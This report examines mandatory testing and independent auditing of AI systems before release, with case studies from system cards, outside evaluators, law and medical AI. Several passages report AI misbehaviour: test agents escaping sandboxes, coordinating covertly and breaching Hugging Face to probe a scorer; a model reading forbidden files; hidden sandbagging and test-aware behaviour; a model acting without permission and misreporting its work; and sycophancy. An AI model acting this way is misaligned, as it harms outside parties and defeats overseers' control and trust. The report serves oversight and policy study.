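# Mandatory Testing and Independent Auditing of AI Systems Before Release

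## How AI systems are tested before release, and what the terms mean

AI companies test their products before release, as carmakers and drug companies do, but they have mostly chosen the tests, run them and judged the results themselves. Advocates of mandatory testing want to make some of that work a legal duty, and advocates of independent auditing want outsiders to check it. Neither idea is marginal any more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes in the United States alone.

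People on all sides of the debate use words like "test", "audit" and "independent" loosely. The easiest way to define them is to follow one product from training to launch.

### From training to launch

Suppose a company is building a general-purpose chatbot. Its customers will use it for homework and holiday plans, and many will ask it which painkillers they can take together.

Engineers train a neural network on an enormous quantity of text until it is good at predicting what comes next, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. In safety training, which is part of this later stage, they reward answers that, for example, refuse to help with a weapon or send someone with chest pain to a doctor. The trained network is called the model. Engineers save copies called snapshots during training, and testers often work on one of these rather than on the version that is released.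 Some developers also keep a "helpful-only" copy without the trained refusals, because testers cannot measure a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to answer.

Customers use an AI system, which is the model together with its standing instructions, filters, tools and interface. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the system and decides on its release. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its patient website is a deployer. Because the hospital adds its own instructions, its patients use a slightly different system from the one the developer tested.

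Testing a model can give different results from testing the system built around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products built on the same network. Fable is open to everyone and has filters for risky biology and hacking requests; on most interfaces, a request that trips a filter goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos is for vetted users and relaxes some of the filters. On hacking tests, Mythos 5.1 substantially beats most of its predecessors, while Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is answering the requests. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to its launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The filters can also hinder outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article from June 2026, reports that several organisations that wanted to measure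 the earlier Fable 5 model could not fully evaluate it, because they had access only to the system, which refused or rerouted some of their test prompts.

The developer then runs in-house evaluations. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model or system can do or tends to do. For the imagined chatbot, staff write 2,000 medical questions, and doctors grade the answers and find 14 dangerous ones, a rate of 0.7%. After more safety training, staff run the questions again and count eight, or 0.4%. Real evaluations range from question sets like this one to long practical tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a virology exam with images, on which it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. It also had the model try to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

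Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. A red-teamer might tell our chatbot she is a nurse, or spread one forbidden question over twenty innocent-looking messages. The results can depend a good deal on who does the attacking. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical weapon, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero out of four. The same exercises, which mostly used a helpful-only copy of the model, also revealed a more general weakness. Some of the dose figures were guesses, and people who didn't know enough to challenge the model's errors tended to carry them forward.

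Some developers then have outsiders test the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the timetable of one such test. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's new model on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused every one. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, including one that refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio submitted its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. An ordinary user would probably never have encountered the fault, because the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. But filters can fail, and SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to fix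 the underlying model before launch.

The developer then has to judge the results. Anthropic compares them with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for catastrophic risks. A model crosses one threshold if it could substitute for the few specialists able to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not, "with some uncertainty". No single score determines this judgment. In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the procedure as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He thinks the decisions are mostly right, but he wants Anthropic to state what number would have reversed the biology decision.

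He does dispute one of them. In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for speeding up AI research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, estimated in November that the speed-up inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still did not treat the threshold as crossed for Mythos 5.2. Although 1.9 is less than a doubling, the range reaches 3, so the margin is not comfortable.

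The developer can release the model, release it with added safeguards, or withhold it. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in the spring of 2026 because, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos*, it would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A model may also have to pass a test before the developer's own staff can use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits) that can block such internal use.

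On launch day the developer usually publishes a system card, a document it writes itself to report a model's tests and known risks. Anthropic issues one with each model and, separately, a periodic risk report covering all its models. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Developers sometimes have to correct these documents after publication. Anthropic, for example, amended its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview a day after publishing it, so that its summary of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, matched the group's latest version.

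Testing continues after launch. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways round its safeguards. Through similar checks, the makers of our chatbot could soon learn that real people ask about painkillers in ways the 2,000 questions did not cover.

### Evaluation, audit, certificate, licence

Measuring how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is an evaluation, and 0.4% is its result. An audit is a check of the company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. Suppose the standard is the company's own policy, which forbids a launch if the rate is above 0.5%. The auditor would want to know whether the snapshot the doctors graded was the one that shipped. She would also ask whether the test questions got into the extra training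 between the two runs, since that would explain the improvement. Finally, she would notice that eight bad answers in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.8%, so the company may have broken its own rule without knowing it.

Certification is a written declaration by a recognised body that a product or company meets a published standard. A licence is an authority's permission to sell, and selling without one is unlawful. A company can have some of these without the others. For example, it can run an excellent evaluation that nobody audits, or hold a certificate in a country that doesn't require a licence.

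Companies do not always distinguish evaluations from audits. Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit" measures how often a model misbehaves across many test conversations, so in the terms used here it is an evaluation. METR (2026) is more careful, noting in its summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 that it was collecting evidence about the model's research abilities and was not verifying whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. METR's tests were therefore also an evaluation, and they do not confirm that Anthropic followed its rules.

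The other distinction is who does the checking. A developer that tests its own chatbot is doing a first-party check. A hospital that tries the chatbot on its own sample of patient questions before buying it is doing a second-party check, because it is a customer with a stake in the answer. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer. Any of these parties can do an evaluation or an audit.

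A third-party tester is not necessarily independent, meaning free from payment, pressure or ties that reward a favourable finding. METR (2026) took no payment for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 and drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. This arrangement is much better than a company evaluating its own model, but nobody designing an audit from scratch would set it up this way.

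### What the leading developers test for, and what they leave out

The September card for Mythos 5.1 is fairly typical of late-2026 practice. It has sections on catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the safety of AI agents that act on a user's behalf, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. These sections include tests on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and political bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much of the same ground and adds a long chapter on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. It also has separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update, includes two sets of mental-health tests, so developers do not limit such testing to flagship launches.

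The imagined chatbot would fall under health, which both companies test with HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. OpenAI gives health its own chapter, whereas Anthropic reports HealthBench under capabilities, alongside coding and mathematics. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, so a poor score on everyday medical advice would presumably cross none of its thresholds. Anthropic might well delay a launch over such a score anyway, but outsiders would have no stated rule to hold it to.

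Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Its cards list METR as an outside tester for research ability and, for Mythos 5.2, also list the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. OpenAI names AISI and Apollo Research for alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. Some outside results are published only after the product is released. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. AISI ran those tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the results describe the model alone rather than the safeguarded system that customers use.

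The cards do include unfavorable findings. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access.

These documents have some clear gaps. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*; the card for 5.1 describes the training data in a paragraph. The public version of Anthropic's risk report leaves out many of the company's main indicators of how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's contribution to the 5.1 card rests partly on a source that METR could not reveal. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of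 evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to a gap in the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic's own analysis found that in 43% of test conversations the model detected that it was being tested and this affected a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The card offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because the direction determines whether the other scores look too good or too bad.

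### What changed during 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the best summary of outside assessment at the end of 2025. It defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, meaning those no more than a year behind the best. It found that most outside assessments relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. When developers gave assessors more access, they did so under one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper calls for outsiders to have secure access to confidential material so they can check whether developers' safety and security claims are true and assess their products and working methods against the relevant standards. The best practice at the time reached only the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance.

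Access has since deepened for at least one evaluator, METR, at one company, Anthropic. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks with little information from Anthropic, and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, a few months later, it had scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten working days with the model. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's research as a whole and drew on far more internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, so readers have at least a rough idea of what is missing.

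Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did something closer to an audit in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checking the company's own argument about risk instead of running new tests. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but cut nothing. The three METR researchers expect the terms of future reviews to differ. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko's article on the plan, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Outside evaluators have better access than they did a year ago, but it still depends on what each developer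 agrees to.

Three questions remain. Why require testing before release, when a developer could launch a system and fix faults as they appear? Who should do the testing, given that the people who know a system best are the ones selling it? And how can a chatbot's makers find out whether it is safe without using the people who ask it about painkillers as test subjects?

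## What counts as a release

A law that requires companies to test a system "before release" has to define when release happens. Choosing the day of public launch, which seems natural, can miss both earlier use and later changes. Suppose the company's staff began using the imagined medical chatbot in March, forty hospitals tried a preview in May, the public got it in June, and engineers had rewritten its standing instructions eleven times by December. Patients would have been reading its advice for a month before launch, and by December they would be using a version that no doctor had graded.

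It makes more sense to define a release as the step that exposes people outside the development team to a system, whether they type questions into it themselves or get its advice through someone else, such as a nurse who reads it out to a patient. This definition has some awkward results, but it follows the reason for testing, which is that outsiders can be harmed and mostly have no way to check the system for themselves.

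### Hard cases

Companies often use a new model in-house before offering it to the public, a practice called internal deployment. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Under the definition, a model used only by its development team has not been released, but giving it to payroll and sales staff as well counts as a small release. That is probably right, because a payroll clerk knows little more about the model's faults than a customer does. A model that writes code for the company's products is harder to classify, because customers use the code but not the model.

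A preview for selected customers is a release, even if only a few receive it. An update to a live model is also a release, because it exposes every existing user to something new. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Giving outside testers access under contract does not count as a release, because they are doing part of the development team's job.

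Deployers can make releases too. If one of the forty hospitals trains the chatbot further on its own patient letters (fine-tuning), it creates a version that the developer never tested, and the extra training can weaken some of the model's refusals. The hospital, rather than the developer, then exposes patients to that version, and it probably has no red-teamers.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Developers cannot undo this kind of release. The European Commission's AI Office can ask a company to withdraw or recall a model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but a recall does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded. A test meant to affect the release decision therefore has to come before publication.

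A new system instruction is the easiest change to overlook, because the model itself doesn't change. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler in public replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code that supplies the bot's instructions, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours and included instructions not to be afraid of offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post being answered. According to xAI, this led Grok to answer extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI had also deleted a separate instruction about "politically incorrect" claims on July 8, so outsiders can't be certain which instruction was responsible. But if xAI was right that the model had not changed, even a perfect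 test of the model on July 6 would have given no warning. Under the exposure definition, the change was a release because people on X encountered a new system on July 8.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must break in and retrieve a hidden string of text. The models worked as agents, and each agent was supposed to be alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. To find the upper limit of their abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

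Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898, and agents that got stuck on these rarely gave up. Some found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board in under a week. The agents got onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

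By July 11 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging, and also used accounts on four other services. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had found the answers honestly. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents declined to take part and noted in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

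Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company linked it to the attack a day later. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, during training, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what that activity meant.

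METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They had around 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its own handling of the incident from the review, so OpenAI is the only source for the missed warnings.

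OpenAI (2026) at first described the most capable model involved as "pre-release". A week later it corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The correction matters legally because a duty to test before public launch would never have applied to the prototype. It would eventually have applied to a pre-release model, though too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also played a smaller part, but in a stripped-down system that had not been released. OpenAI later found that the kind of setup Sol's customers get, with the standing instructions and surrounding software of ChatGPT, can cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

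The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General uses the word differently in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The word fits in that Hugging Face was exposed to the model, but it makes an accident sound like a launch. It seems clearer to say that outsiders can be exposed to a model without a release, and that a testing law covering only releases will miss such exposure.

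Soares reports a similar incident, in which a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes another, in which an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without authorisation.

OpenAI deactivated the prototype and paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold. On November 16 California sued, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable, given how OpenAI tested its models, and quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta,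 calling it "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer. California's case does not depend on a launch date, because the state objects to how OpenAI ran dangerous models, regardless of who was meant to use them. Advocates of mandatory testing, however, want a safeguard that applies before the harm rather than a lawsuit afterward.

### How the laws fix the date

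California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a frontier model before or when it "deploys" the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A preview for forty hospitals would therefore count, unlike access for red-teamers. The developer must report again when it deploys a "substantially modified" version, a phrase the law does not define. The Grok change would probably not qualify, because a system instruction is not part of the model. Pistillo points out that the law separately requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

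The EU's AI Act grew out of product-safety law and has two main triggers. "Placing on the market" is the first time a company makes a model or system available on the EU market, even for free. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use, including the company's own use within the EU. As a rough test for fine-tuning, the Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A hospital fine-tuning a model would use far less than that, and changing a model's instructions involves no training.

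It is unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo argues that if OpenAI's staff in an EU office use an in-house coding agent, OpenAI has arguably put a system into service for its own use. Under one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that guide interpretation), when a company builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

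The July case raises the narrower question of whether an agent that escapes during testing has been released. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this settles the question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him telling Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

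The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this phrase refers to temporary trials with human participants and prior approval, so it hardly describes an agent's escape onto the internet. The text seems to support Scannell on the prototype. The Commission has a stronger case on GPT-5.6 Sol, because continuing duties apply to a model already on the market. A practical weakness of the Commission's wider reading is that a test becomes subject to the law only after it has gone wrong. The threat of a fine may make companies more careful, but nobody inspects the sandbox beforehand. The courts may have to decide. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

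### Testing earlier, or testing again

One response to these cases is to apply the duty earlier, before staff start using a model or even during training. The warning signs at OpenAI did appear during training, two months before the break-in. But the July agents escaped from a test, and a law that required hacking tests before internal use would have had OpenAI run something very like ExploitGym, which it was already doing. OpenAI lacked a secure sandbox and someone watching. The company found that the monitoring it already applied to much of its training and internal coding would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not switched that monitoring on for these evaluations. So the earliest duty should probably concern the conditions under which a company may run a powerful model at all, just as laboratories that handle dangerous viruses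 must contain them whether or not they ever sell a vaccine.

Developers can fairly object that fully evaluating every model would overwhelm any testing team, because they train many experimental models, abandon most of them, and save a long series of snapshots of the rest. The objection applies less to containment and monitoring, which a company can set up once and use for many models. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. A similar capability threshold in law would exempt most university groups. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has tested it, so the law would need to use a proxy such as size. A size threshold would have covered the prototype in July, since it was comparable in scale to Sol.

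Another response is to repeat the tests after every material change, but the objection about pace is stronger here. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days. At that rate, a tester could finish about twenty rounds a year on one type of risk, while a company that edits its instructions weekly makes 52 changes. Delaying a change can also be dangerous. xAI stopped Grok's outbursts partly by changing its instructions again, and a rule requiring a full outside test first would have forced xAI either to leave the bot running or to take it offline for weeks.

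A sensible rule would base the required testing on what has changed. Software can rerun the chatbot's 2,000 medical questions after every edit and flag the answers that have changed, so that doctors review only those. Outside testers would return for a new model, new tools or a large shift in the results. Urgent repairs could go live first and be tested afterwards. Testing Grok's replies to a few hundred extremist posts would quite likely have exposed its fault before launch, though someone would have had to think of including such posts.

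Someone still has to decide which changes are material, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to say that hardly any are. The computing power a change requires is a poor guide, because the Grok change needed no training but greatly altered the bot's behaviour. It would be better to call a change material when it noticeably alters the system's answers. To find out, the company would have to run at least the inexpensive tests after every change.

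## The argument for testing before release

A company could skip most of this work, launch its system and repair faults as users report them. A good deal of ordinary software reaches the public that way. The argument for testing AI systems first has four premises:

1. Inadequately tested AI systems have caused serious harm.
2. Tests available beforehand would have revealed a good part of it.
3. A developer that learns of a fault before release changes what it releases.
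4. Repairs after release come too late for the people already harmed.

If all four premises are true, developers should test their systems before the public uses them. These premises alone do not show that the law should require testing or that outsiders should do it, because a company could accept all four and test thoroughly by choice. The premises can also be true to different degrees. Hardly anyone denies that some AI systems have done some harm, so the strength of the argument depends largely on how serious the harm was and how much of it tests would have caught.

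### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. The model is far simpler than a chatbot, but hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, and outside researchers have since checked it several times.

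The best-known check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Its main measure was the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

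Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had also spotted many of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have given doctors useful information in about 7% of all sepsis cases.

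Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two accuracy figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by using signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition, but thought that definition was wrong for patients. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The Michigan result also comes from only one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level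 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside checks of the model, so it did about as well as Epic had reported in some places and worse than chance in at least one.

The case is strong evidence that a test could have revealed the fault. The researchers needed only hospital records and a sensible definition of sepsis, and they exposed no patient to anything new. Epic or any large hospital could have run a similar test on older records before turning on the alerts.

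The study is weaker evidence of serious harm, because the researchers counted missed cases and did not estimate how many people died as a result. A patient whom the alarm misses still has doctors and nurses, and may get the same care she would have had without it. She is worse off if the staff relax because the alarm is silent, or if they have started to ignore it because seven out of eight alerts are false. Both are plausible, but the study does not show how often either happened.

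Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) was the first outside check of this version at several health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same sites. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up. But the hospitals had once again adopted the model before a study of this size showed that it worked.

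### Recalls of medical devices

The sepsis model is famous because it did badly, so its case is weak evidence of how often poor testing leads to trouble. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at all 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by late 2024. Nearly all had come through a route that does not require companies to test their devices on patients first. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (uncertainty range 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it.

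Testing may explain this result by keeping bad devices off the market. But careful companies may also both test more and build better products, in which case forcing a careless company to test would help less than the figure implies. Another result from the same analysis shows the risk of reading too much into such numbers. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast, but a large company may just sell more devices and so have more customers who might notice a fault.

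There are other reasons for caution. A recall is a correction and does not necessarily mean that anyone was hurt. The researchers relied on public summaries, so they would have counted a device as untested if the company had tested it but not reported doing so. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers, but it offered no others. A regulator could get much better evidence by requiring validation for some kinds of device a year or two before others and comparing the recalls.

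The timing of the recalls is perhaps stronger evidence than the odds. About 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route. A fault that appears so soon was probably present at release, so a test beforehand could have found it.

### A flattering update and a shelved model

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a better example for chatbots, because OpenAI published an unusually frank account of it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model's sycophancy included validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive acts, as well as complimenting them.

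OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before launching the GPT-4o update. It tested the model with sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. In-house experts spent time talking to the model. Safety tests covered malicious users and some sensitive topics, such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The results on the question sets generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI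 had to weigh the good results against these experts' unease, and it decided to launch. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the launch tests measured it.

The A/B test was unlikely to help because OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to judge the result. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a test of what they like will favour a flattering model.

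The update went out on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fortune quoted its reply to a user who claimed to be God: "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI tester, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the chatbot had been encouraging grand delusions and self-harm.

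OpenAI did not publish a count of the people harmed, and one would be hard to make. But if 200 million people used the update and one in 100,000 of them did something harmful because the chatbot encouraged it, that would be 2,000 people. The real figure could be far lower or higher, so the case is stronger evidence that many people were exposed to a bad fault than that the fault caused serious harm.

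OpenAI had reason to test for sycophancy before release. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and it had research under way on related problems. A sceptic can object that the missing test is obvious only in hindsight, since a chatbot can misbehave in countless ways and a company that had tested for flattery might have missed something else. But a developer can use its own rules as a list of things to test. Adler asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Staff could have given the old and new versions a few hundred foolish plans and false beliefs and counted how often each version agreed. Users noticed the change within days, so the test would very likely have shown the difference.

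OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. Until then it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress and had not let them stop a release. In September 2026 those tests helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, but worse at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at staying within what they had authorised. It went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI dropped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

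OpenAI launched a model in 2025 despite a warning, but in 2026 it responded to a warning by not launching. One difference is that the later warning came from tests comparing the model with its predecessor, whereas the earlier one was an impression. The pressure on the company also differed. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Outsiders cannot tell how much each difference mattered. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

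Test findings more often lead a company to change its safeguards than to stop a launch. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for release. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also led to a repair rather than a cancellation. These cases show that a company may willingly change what it releases because of test findings, but not that it will do so when the finding is vague, the launch is close and nobody outside the company is watching.

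### Repairs that come too late

A repair cannot help someone who has already been harmed, but the objection is that this often hardly matters. If a chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong, the error does no lasting damage and the developer can correct it. A company can change a chatbot far faster than a carmaker can replace brakes, and people go without something useful while the company tests. For minor faults, launching early and repairing quickly may well be better for users overall.

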